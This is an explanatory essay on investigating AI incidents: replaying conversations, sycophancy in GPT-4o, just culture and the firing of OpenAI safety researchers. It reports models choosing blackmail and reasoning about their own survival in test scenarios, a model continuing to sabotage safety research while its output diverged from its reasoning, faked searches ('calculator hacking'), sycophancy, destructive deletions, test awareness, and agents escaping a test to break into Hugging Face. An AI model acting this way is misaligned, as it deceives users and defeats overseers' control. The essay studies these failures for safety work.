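The rollback is further evidence against a single root cause. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to the Times these included GG. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its improvements in maths, science and coding. If GG was sycophantic too, the changes introduced in HH can't be the whole explanation. A team that had named the thumbs-up signal as the root cause and stopped investigating would have left hundreds of millions of people using a model with a milder form of the same fault.

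### What the testers' remarks were worth

OpenAI's postmortem is unusually frank, and the organisational part is the most valuable. But OpenAI wrote it a week after a public embarrassment, and one of its main lessons may partly reflect hindsight. The company wrote that, looking back, the testers' remarks "were hinting at something important" and that it should have paid closer attention. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had made such remarks before launches that turned out fine.

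Without that number, nobody can tell how much attention the remarks deserved. Suppose three of a company's 50 launches went badly, and before each of those three, testers said that the model felt off. If they also said so before 20 of the 47 harmless launches, a launch that follows such a remark has a 3 in 23 chance of going badly, or 13%. If they said so before only two of the harmless ones, the chance is 3 in 5, or 60%. Launching despite the remark could be a sensible decision that turned out badly in the first case, but would be reckless in the second.

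OpenAI promised to block future launches based on such impressions, even when the A/B results look good. Under the first set of numbers, stopping for every such remark would delay 20 harmless launches to prevent three bad ones. That may well be worthwhile for a product with 500 million weekly users, but the company should know how many harmless launches it would be delaying.

OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before the postmortem, too few to estimate a rate. It could count smaller updates and rejected candidates too. It could also give the testers' notes on all these versions, without dates or results, to people who hadn't been involved and ask which versions they would have held back.

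The wording of the remarks matters as much as their number, and the two accounts differ on it. OpenAI says that its testers weren't explicitly looking for sycophancy, that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and that some felt the model was slightly off. The Times reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. According to three employees, the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A specific warning about the fault that later appeared is much stronger evidence than vague unease, and presumably much rarer before harmless launches. The employees spoke to reporters months later, when everyone knew what had happened, and hindsight may have made their memories more specific. The Slack messages are dated, so OpenAI could easily check what the team said before 25 April.

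The missing test is a firmer finding because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on how the launch turned out. A researcher had described the danger of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy by 2022. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. An investigator who knew these facts but nothing about the complaints could have told OpenAI on 24 April that it was about to launch a model without checking for a fault it already knew about.

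## Running the conversation again to test a suspected cause

A list of contributing factors usually includes some guesses. Unlike a hospital, an AI developer can test these guesses by rerunning the conversation hundreds of times and changing the suspected cause of the failure.

The repetition is necessary because a chatbot's reply is partly random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software draws one. A setting called the *temperature* controls how often it draws an unlikely one. The man in the harbour town therefore got one of many replies the model could have written, and the transcript doesn't show whether it was typical.

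Anthropic ran a similar test for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. It took internal coding sessions in which Claude had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and cut each one off just before the destructive action. Models continuing from there acted destructively less than half the time.

### What a faithful replay needs

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have access to the AI system and information about its tools, as well as the logs. The table lists what a team needs for a replay.

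| What the team needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model | A newer version lacks the fault, and the team decides that nothing was wrong |
| The system prompt, with any instructions the software added during the conversation | The replay omits the instruction that caused the reply |
| The text the model received, including stored memories | The replay includes the night in the parked car, which the software had dropped from the original |
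| The results of web searches and other tools | A new search returns different pages, perhaps with news of the break-in |
| The temperature and other sampling settings | The failure appears more or less often than it did for users |

The company has to keep retired models in working order for at least as long as it may keep the conversations.

Small mismatches between a replay and real use can ruin the result. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used replays to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would do arithmetic in the web browser tool while behaving as if it had run a search, a fault they call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They mainly blame differences between the replay and the live product, and suspect that the biggest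 was the software they used to sample replies.

A team can look for such differences by replaying a large sample of conversations with the model that originally answered them. If a known fault appears in 1% of the original replies and 0.1% of the replayed ones, something is wrong with the replay set-up.

Replays are harder when the model can use tools, because an agent that deleted a customer's files might delete them again. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses. They then asked another model to tell a real session from a simulated one, and at first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

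### Counting the failures

The team starts by replaying the conversation unchanged. Before doing so, it should write down what counts as a failure, such as any reply that would help the man avoid cameras. Otherwise, it may adjust the definition as it reads the replies.

Suppose 6 of 200 replays fail. The estimated failure rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. At that rate, an engineer who ran only ten replays would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures and might close the case as impossible to reproduce.

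A rate of 3% sounds low, but if a thousand angry users ask similar questions each month, about 30 get a harmful answer.

A model can do the first reading of the 200 replies, but its mistakes matter a lot when failures are rare. If it marks 2% of the good replies as failures, it adds about four false failures to the six real ones. A person should therefore check every reply it marks and some of those it passes.

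Small differences between rates take many replays to detect. Suppose an engineer thinks that a new system prompt lowers the failure rate from 3% to 1%. With 200 replays of each version, the expected result is six failures against two. Even if the prompt had no effect, eight failures would split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, by the usual 95% standard, the number of replays for each version is roughly:

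(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 764

Here 1.96 comes from the 95% standard and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The total is about 1,500 replays. Larger effects take far fewer replays to detect, and a rise from 3% to 12% takes only about 130 replays of each version.

### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing failures with well-handled conversations suggested that the model relies too much on the user's latest message. The team can test this by replaying a conversation with parts removed. In the harbour-town case, the last message included a remark that the manager was going to find out what it feels like. The team could delete that remark in one version and the mention of the night in the parked car in another. The results below are invented.

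| Version | Failures in 200 replays | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Without the remark about the manager | 24 | 12% | 8.2% to 17.2% |
| Without the night in the parked car | 8 | 4% | 2.0% to 7.7% |

Without the remark, the model is about four times as likely to help, even though the parked car is still in the conversation. Removing the car makes little visible difference, which suggests that the model hardly uses that detail. Engineers now have a reason to work on how the model treats earlier messages.

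The team should also test changes in pairs, because two changes that look harmless separately can cause a failure together, as OpenAI believes happened with the GPT-4o update.

A deleted message can still influence the replay through the model's earlier replies. If the model had told the man that his anger outside the house was understandable, that sentence stays in the conversation. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found a similar effect within a model's written reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 cases in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint, kept part of the reasoning and let the model continue. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the wrong answer.

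It would therefore be sensible to have the model rewrite its later replies after a deletion. But the man's later messages would still respond to the old replies, so a heavily altered conversation can stop making sense.

Text that an investigator writes for the model can also mislead the investigator. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into models' reasoning to discourage the models from blackmailing someone in an invented scenario. Handwritten sentences had little effect, but sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. An investigator who tried only the handwritten version might have concluded that doubts or ethical concerns don't affect what the model does.

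In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) avoid some of the randomness by keeping the response fixed. They alter the prompt and measure how the model's probabilities for the next word change at each point in that response. A developer could use this to find which parts of the camera reply the parked car influenced. But the model could fail in other ways, so altering the prompt could make the recorded wording less likely without making harmful replies rarer. Im and colleagues treat their results as hypotheses to test further.

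### Trying similar conversations

Replaying one conversation 200 times provides good evidence about that conversation but very little about others. Once the team has a suspected cause, it usually learns more by replaying 50 similar conversations 20 times each. Suppose 30 of those 1,000 replays fail, and 27 of the failures come from the six conversations in Spanish. The overall failure rate is still 3%, but the rate in Spanish is over 22%, which the team could not have learned from the harbour-town conversation alone.

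Some faults appear in almost any set of conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had OpenAI's models write new final replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the one in live use, even though the conversations were years older than the fault. This strongly suggests that the cause was in the model or its software rather than in anything unusual about its users. The public chats were much less useful for predicting faults connected with long tasks and tools, where forecast errors were about 37 times larger than for other faults.

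The team can also make the request more harmful and see whether the model still complies. For example, the man could ask how to disable the camera. The Decoder reported in August 2026 that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wants incident investigations to examine whether an agent would have done something more severe in different circumstances. Such a test may show that a near miss is less reassuring than it first looked.

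### What makes the failure likelier

If a model fails in 3% of replays, there may be no satisfying explanation for why it failed in the incident, because the same model given the same text usually did something else. The team can still find out what makes the failure more likely. In the invented results, the failure rate rises from 3% to 12% when the user hides his anger, which is more useful to an engineer than a story about one reply.

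Replaying the conversation also reduces hindsight bias. The counts are the same whether the man broke into the clinic or went to bed, and a failure that happens in 3% of replays is not inevitable. If the person marking the replies doesn't know the outcome or which version produced each reply, neither can bias the marks.

But investigators still choose which conversation to replay and what to alter, and knowing about the break-in will make them focus on the parked car. They may also keep trying changes until one seems to matter. If they test 20 alterations that have no effect, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter at the usual 95% standard. Any promising result therefore needs a second set of replays, which the team plans before seeing the new results.

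### How OpenAI and Anthropic use real conversations

In December 2025, OpenAI described *production evaluations*, which test models on real conversations, and in June 2026 it reported a larger study. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for up to 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then compared the forecasts from these checks with what happened after release. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

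OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues looked at the 13 cases in which the rate of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. It did better mainly where rates had changed a lot, which is when a company most needs a forecast.

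OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. Williams and colleagues add that they revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Settling forecasts before seeing results is a reasonable precaution against hindsight, and reviewers could do the same by first writing down what they expect each alteration to do.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A team that has one example of a rare failure can replay that conversation and others like it, where the failure may be far more common.

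Anthropic uses older conversations to test whether a newer model can recover from a bad start. It took real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, which users had submitted as feedback, and had newer models continue them from partway through. The older Claude Opus 4.1 handled 36% of these conversations appropriately, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 91% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic considers this a hard test because the model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them.

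The results were much worse in a similar test of sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Yet all three had done much better than Opus 4.1 in invented conversations where another model played the user. Anthropic suggests that Haiku did best at correcting course because its training emphasised pushback, which users can find excessive.

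These figures don't show how often Claude fails in ordinary use. The conversations began with older models, and Anthropic ran the tests without the Claude app's system prompt. For the same reason, a team looking for the cause of an incident should use the model that wrote the original replies. In the Mythos test, the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used, although Mythos Preview was less destructive in both sets of sessions.

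### When the model explains itself

If reviewers skip the replays and ask the model why it told the man about the cameras, it will write a plausible answer that may have nothing to do with the cause.

Even the reasoning a model writes before acting can mislead. In the blackmail scenario, models sometimes wrote statements like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues regenerated the reasoning from each sentence 100 times, and found that removing such statements hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences in which a model planned what to do had more effect. An investigator who read only one transcript would probably have blamed self-preservation for the blackmail.

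Outside testers gave early versions of Claude Mythos Preview unfinished work in which a model had begun to undermine AI safety research. One version continued the attempt in 12% of cases, and a later one in 7%. In 65% of the cases where the model continued, its output did not match its written reasoning. A model's explanation of its own behavior is therefore best treated as one more suspected cause to test by replay.

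### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a replay as a test may behave better than it did with the user, and the team would then underestimate the failure rate. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

Replays of real chats seem fairly hard for models to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but nearly 100% of the conversations from traditional tests. But when Anthropic's outside testers rebuilt real tasks with testing software, Mythos Preview could tell them from real use with 78% accuracy. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

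The team can give a fresh copy of the model a mixture of original and replayed conversations and ask it which are tests. If it identifies the replays, the team should look for clues such as an odd file name or tool output that is too neat. But a model that can't identify the replays when asked may still behave differently in them.

### When the disguise removes the failure

Replacing the veterinary clinic with a dental surgery protects the man but also alters the conversation. Even changing a name can matter. When Macar and colleagues had a model assess the same CV under names suggesting different genders and ethnic backgrounds, the names shifted its reasoning about whether to interview the candidate.

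The team can measure the disguise's effect by replaying both versions. Suppose the original fails in 6 of 200 replays and the disguised version in none. If the disguise had no effect, a split that uneven would happen only about 3% of the time, so the new details have probably removed part of the cause. The team could then restore the original details one at a time until the failure returns. Software can run the original inside the restricted store and report only the counts, so nobody else has to read it.

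OpenAI automatically removed identifying information before the replays, and its forecasts were still usually fairly close. This is somewhat reassuring about averages over many conversations, but a single case can depend on one detail, such as the room where the clinic keeps its drugs.

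## Holding people to account without discouraging reports

Replays show how often the model fails, but not why a reviewer closed a case in under a minute or what worried an engineer before a launch. Only the people involved can explain those things, and they may keep quiet if they could lose their jobs for answering honestly. Lucian Leape, a Harvard professor of public health, told the US Congress in the late 1990s that punishing people for mistakes was the single greatest obstacle to preventing them.

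*Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx, 2001) cites this testimony but rejects a promise never to blame anyone, because some mishaps involve drunkenness or malice. A *just culture* is a compromise in which staff can report honest errors without punishment, while the organisation still punishes reckless conduct. The main difficulty is distinguishing honest errors from reckless conduct.

### One dismissal, judged three ways

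In an invented case, a man uploads a photo of a supermarket's staff rota and asks a chatbot when one of the cashiers finishes work. A classifier flags the chat. The reviewer, who has a target of ninety flags an hour, assumes he is giving the cashier a lift and dismisses the flag after forty seconds to keep up. Thirty messages earlier, he had written that the cashier was his former girlfriend and had blocked his number. Two days later he waits for her in the car park and breaks her wrist. The company's guidance tells reviewers to read back at least fifty messages, which takes about three minutes.

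The psychologist James Reason published a test for such cases in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). An investigator works through a series of questions:

- Did the person intend both the action and the harm?
- Had the person taken alcohol or drugs, and if so, was there a medical reason?
- Did the person knowingly break a safety rule, and was that rule available, workable, intelligible and correct?
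- Would colleagues with similar training have done the same in that situation? (This is the *substitution test*.)
- Does the person have a history of unsafe acts?

The reviewer didn't intend any harm and was sober, but she knowingly skipped the earlier messages. If she had followed the guidance, she would have cleared 20 flags an hour instead of 90, so the rule was unworkable and most of the responsibility lies with the company. If the logs show that 26 of the 30 reviewers on her shift also spent less than a minute on such flags, that would support this conclusion, and she would pass the substitution test too.

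Envision, an American healthcare company, also has managers ask themselves whether they would have made the same error. This question is risky when a manager already knows about the broken wrist, because hindsight can bias the answer.

In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx uses examples from driving to explain three classes of behaviour. *Human error* is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit. *At-risk behaviour* is a shortcut that someone has come to believe is safe. *Reckless behaviour* is choosing to put others in harm's way, as a drunk driver does. A manager should support the person who made an error, coach the one who took a shortcut, and punish the reckless one. The table shows how small changes to the facts would alter the verdict on the reviewer.

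| What the reviewer did | Reason's test | Marx's class |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to escalate the chat but clicked the wrong button | Blameless error, if colleagues make the same slip | Human error |
| Skipped the earlier messages, as most of her shift do | Violation caused by an unworkable rule | At-risk behaviour |
| Read that the cashier had blocked the man, but dismissed the flag to avoid paperwork | Possible reckless violation | Reckless behaviour |

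The broken wrist doesn't appear in the table because Marx wants managers to judge the risk people chose to take, regardless of the outcome. In one of his examples, a blood bank technologist forges a colleague's initials to avoid asking a supervisor for a second check. Marx calls this reckless even though the patient gets the right blood.

Another of Marx's examples is much closer to the reviewer's case. A hospital worker draws a patient's blood and, because the lights are bothering the patient, breaks the rules by leaving the bedside to label the tubes. At the nurses' station she picks up someone else's tube by mistake and labels it too. The patient later has a bad reaction to a transfusion. Marx asks whether the worker would have told the same story if she had expected punishment. She might have insisted that she had followed the procedure, and the hospital would not have known how the mix-up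 happened.

In the later editions of *Just Culture*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker takes a *restorative* approach to accountability. He asks who got hurt, what they need, and who has an obligation to provide it, rather than which rule someone broke and what they deserve for it.

In the supermarket case, the cashier needs protection from the man and an explanation of how he learned when she finished work. The reviewer may need counselling, and her colleagues need a target they can meet without skipping messages. The company has to provide most of this. The reviewer is still accountable, but she meets that obligation by explaining exactly what she did and helping to redesign the queue.

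Giving the cashier an explanation is the hardest part, because it could reveal the man's private messages, and the company's lawyers may worry about admitting fault. The company could at least tell her that its software raised an alarm and that a reviewer had forty seconds to assess it.

### How aviation made it safe to report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

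The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, started a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots had reason not to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over reporting a year later through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

The FAA can still find that a pilot who reports to ASRS broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, didn't involve a crime or an accident, and doesn't show that the pilot is unfit to fly. The pilot must also have sent the report within ten days and have no other FAA finding in the past five years. The deadline gives pilots a reason to report before they know whether anyone noticed.

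The European Union went further with Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. It requires pilots, controllers and other aviation staff to report certain events within 72 hours, and it forbids employers from using the information in a report against the person who sent it or anyone mentioned in it. Contractors have the same protection as employees. The exceptions are wilful misconduct and a serious, obvious disregard of risk. Governments must also not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they learn about only from a report, but national criminal law takes priority, so a prosecutor can still bring a case.

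An AI company could offer its reviewers a similar waiver. A reviewer who realises that she dismissed the rota chat too quickly could report the mistake without penalty. Ten days would be too long to allow for reporting, since the man may already be on his way to the car park, so the company should give the strongest protection to mistakes that staff report the same day. The waiver should not cover forging records or looking up people the reviewer knows. Reviewers would still be reporting their mistakes to the organisation that can punish them, and American aviation gave up a similar arrangement after a year. An outside organisation could receive the reports instead, though it would need access to some very private conversations.

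### Blameless postmortems

Software companies developed a similar idea while relying far less on law. A *postmortem* is a written account of an outage or other failure, what people did about it and what the company will change. John Allspaw described the blameless version in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), when he was a manager at the online marketplace Etsy. Engineers who had contributed to an accident gave a detailed account of what they did, saw and expected to happen, and the company promised not to punish them for it. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) adds a working assumption that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had.

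GitLab, which hosts software code, showed in 2017 that such an account can even be public. A tired engineer trying to fix a database deleted the live copy by mistake, and the company then discovered that its backups weren't working. It lost about six hours of customers' data. In its long published account, GitLab called the engineer "team-member-1" and wrote mostly about the backups, which teach readers much more than the engineer's name would.

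Assuming good intentions works well when reviewing outages because people almost never cause them on purpose. It is less safe for flagged conversations, where an employee may have snooped or shared a user's messages with a friend. A company can start with the same assumption but should drop it if the access log contains evidence of misconduct. It should also have people other than the incident reviewers investigate misconduct, so that an employee who tells the reviewers about a slow queue doesn't unexpectedly help get a colleague fired.

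### Effects on reporting and on safety

Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared eight hospital units and found that those with more open, supportive leadership had higher recorded rates of medication errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to talk about mistakes. A company that introduces a just culture should therefore expect its error count to rise, and shouldn't treat the rise as a failure.

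A 2001 Danish law required air traffic controllers to report incidents and protected them from punishment for doing so. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The protection alone doesn't explain the increase, because the law also made reporting mandatory and widened what controllers reported.

Evidence from hospitals is weaker. *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care* (Parmelli et al., 2012), a Cochrane review, found only four studies good enough to include, and those were too flawed to support any advice to hospitals. In US government surveys of hospital staff, 44% of answers about whether their hospital avoids punishing errors were positive in 2012 and 47% in 2018, although just culture training had become common by then. *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture on Quality and Safety in US Hospitals* (Edwards, 2018) found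 that many hospitals had adopted just culture, but there was little sign that it had made them less punitive.

Mersey Care, an NHS trust in Liverpool, adopted Dekker's restorative approach. Kaur, Dekker and colleagues (2019) reported fewer suspensions and estimated the benefit at about £2.5 million, or roughly 1% of the trust's costs. The study compared one trust before and after the change, and the researchers included Dekker and one of the trust's executives, so it needs repeating elsewhere. It also measured effects on staff and budgets but not on harm to patients.

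Protection from punishment seems fairly likely to increase reports, at least where fear was the main obstacle, but no good study shows how much harm this prevents. Hospital staff also often leave out events because they don't think of them as harm. Similarly, an amnesty wouldn't lead a reviewer to report a mistake they haven't recognized, such as still believing that the man with the rota was offering a lift.

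### Where just culture goes wrong

The boxes in a decision tree look more objective than the judgments that go into them. In 2001 Marx used four overlapping categories, and the worker who mislabelled the tube fell into three of them: human error, negligence and knowing violation. By 2007 he would presumably have called her shortcut at-risk behaviour. The conduct is the same, but "negligence" sounds much worse to a disciplinary panel than "at-risk behaviour".

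What counts as reckless also depends on what colleagues tolerate. Marx told PSNet that everyone would call it reckless for a surgeon to operate without scrubbing in, while doctors on their rounds skipped hand-washing about half the time and nobody even coached them. He concluded that a hospital has to educate its staff about the risk and then enforce the standard, because people drift back if it only declares a behaviour reckless. Tying recklessness to what colleagues tolerate is realistic, but it makes a bad habit easier to excuse as it spreads. For example, if all thirty reviewers skip the earlier messages, every one of them passes the substitution test.

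Status also affects how people judge a lapse. In Marx's surveys, hospital staff judged the same hand-washing lapse very differently depending on whether a doctor or a nurse committed it. People at an AI company might show the same bias when comparing a contractor who misread a chat with a well-known researcher who skipped a test.

A finding that "the system" was at fault can also excuse managers. An investigator should judge the decision to set a target of ninety an hour by the same test as the reviewer's decision. If the manager who set it had no way of knowing that reviewers were skipping messages, the target was an honest mistake. But suppose the manager had seen the logs, received two complaints, and kept the target to save money. That looks like conscious disregard of a visible risk, which is Marx's definition of recklessness. Keeping the target could also have affected every chat in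 the queue.

Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009) that hospitals had become too reluctant to punish anyone. They proposed penalising people who keep ignoring a safety rule, once the rule is well supported and workable and staff have been trained and warned. For hand-washing, the proposed penalties included losing the right to treat patients for a week. A company could adopt this approach for its reviewers, but only after fixing the target, because the rule has to be workable.

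Injured people may also want things that an internal review doesn't give them. *Why do people sue doctors?* (Vincent, Young and Phillips, 1994) surveyed 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action. Some wanted money, but they also wanted an explanation, a change that would protect others, and for staff or the organisation to account for what they had done. The cashier would get none of these from a blameless postmortem that stays inside the company. The company can withhold the reviewer's name from her, but it has no good reason to withhold the target.

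### Contract reviewers and their working conditions

Contract reviewers have the least protection and often the worst work. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, to label violent and sexual text for a safety filter. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Three of them said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70. Workers told the magazine that the material had scarred them mentally. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to American moderators who had developed trauma and other conditions from their work.

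Bad conditions also harm the review. A reviewer who has read threats for six hours may start to miss real ones or see threats where there are none. An investigator should record how long the reviewer had been on shift and what came earlier in the queue, as an aviation investigator checks how long a pilot has been awake.

An AI company's promise not to punish honest errors does little to protect a reviewer if she works for a contractor that can drop her from the project without giving a reason. Contractors also have a motive to hide mistakes if they lose money for each one. The company would have to write the protection into the contract and stop charging the contractor for errors that its workers report themselves. The EU's aviation rules include contracted staff in a similar protection.

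Better pay and counselling would help, and so would more time per flag. Suppose the classifier selects the riskiest 10% of flags, and reviewers get five minutes for each of those and forty seconds for each of the rest. The average rises to 66 seconds, and the target falls to about 55 flags an hour. The company would need about 65% more reviewer time, compared with 350% more to give every flag three minutes.

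A low-paid worker who monitors an automated system can also be blamed for its failures. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to address people's tendency to stop paying attention when monitoring automation. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

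### Engineers, executives and the model

Engineers have more bargaining power than contract reviewers but still have reasons to keep quiet. A postmortem can affect a promotion, and if the incident leads to a lawsuit, the other side's lawyers may read it. Companies often respond by telling staff to put less in writing, which protects the company but leaves the next investigation with less to work from. They would do better to ask for facts and times and discourage speculation about who was careless.

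The substitution test is harder to apply to executives who approve launches, because few people may have made a comparable decision. The company could give several experienced outsiders the evidence available at the time and ask whether they would have launched. It also needs to know what the executive had heard, and people can hide a warning by never writing it down. A short form on which each safety team records its objections before the launch would protect both staff who objected and executives who never received the objection.

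Everyone can avoid this discomfort by blaming the model. "The model hallucinated" or "the agent went rogue" may be accurate, but these statements leave out who trained the model, who tested it and who decided that the tests were good enough. Blaming the model resembles an old habit in aviation of ending an investigation once it had attributed the accident to pilot error. Discipline also has little effect on a model, which has no career to protect and no reason to fear a reprimand.

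An inquiry into OpenAI's Hugging Face incident that examined only the AI agents' behaviour would have missed a reported warning to executives and their response. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about the incident that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives later sent to OpenAI. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

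Investigators can also make the opposite mistake of insisting that an engineer is at fault, when a new kind of model failure may surprise even careful people. They will then probably blame whoever worked on the system last.

### Users whose words are under review

Users don't fit neatly into any of these schemes. They aren't staff, the only code of conduct they agreed to is the terms of service, and nobody interviews them. A learning review should describe what the man with the rota wrote without judging his character, particularly since many users in other flagged chats will be innocent.

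Users who make reports need protection too. Suppose someone writing a thriller finds that the chatbot will explain how to track a person, and sends the chat to the company. If the company bans the writer for asking, other users will learn not to report. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. A company could extend this promise to ordinary users who promptly report a harmful answer, with an exception, like the one in ASRS, for anyone who appears to be planning a crime.

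### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Staff also need to know whether they can speak frankly to an outside investigator. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was partly about this. The company had asked METR, the independent evaluator, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its own investigation. Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

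OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that the company suspected a leak of model designs.

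The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that "talking to METR was my job." In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was still writing its policies for it as the work went on. They say Balesni consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything outside the company.

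Wang's case had a different basis. According to the letter, she had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked IT to remove that access, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the letter says they were still changing. The dates on those policies, and on any approvals Korbak and Balesni received, would largely settle this. Under Reason's test, the company would bear much of the responsibility if staff could not find or understand the rules at the time. If the rules were clear and the three shared secrets anyway, the company had a legitimate complaint, even if their motive was safety. The disappearing messages are inconclusive because they could have been an ordinary security habit or a way to hide a leak, but they also destroyed evidence that might have cleared the researchers.

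If Wang's account is complete, she made an inadvertent error and reported it at once, which is the behaviour aviation tries to protect. OpenAI may have information that contradicts her, but it hasn't published any.

Other employees can become more careful about what they tell an investigator without knowing who is right. According to the letter, colleagues are already afraid to speak, though the people who wrote it are not neutral. OpenAI could reduce the damage by setting out, as they ask, how staff may work with outside safety organisations. For each investigation, it would name the permitted contacts, the material they can see and the channel to use, and appoint someone outside the line of management to hear disputes before anyone loses a job.

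### What California's law protects

Since January 2026, SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, has barred developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to directors at least every quarter.

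The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contract reviewers and most engineers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that some OpenAI employees objected to a decision not to call the police about one dangerous user. This part of the law would probably not protect an employee who made such an objection.

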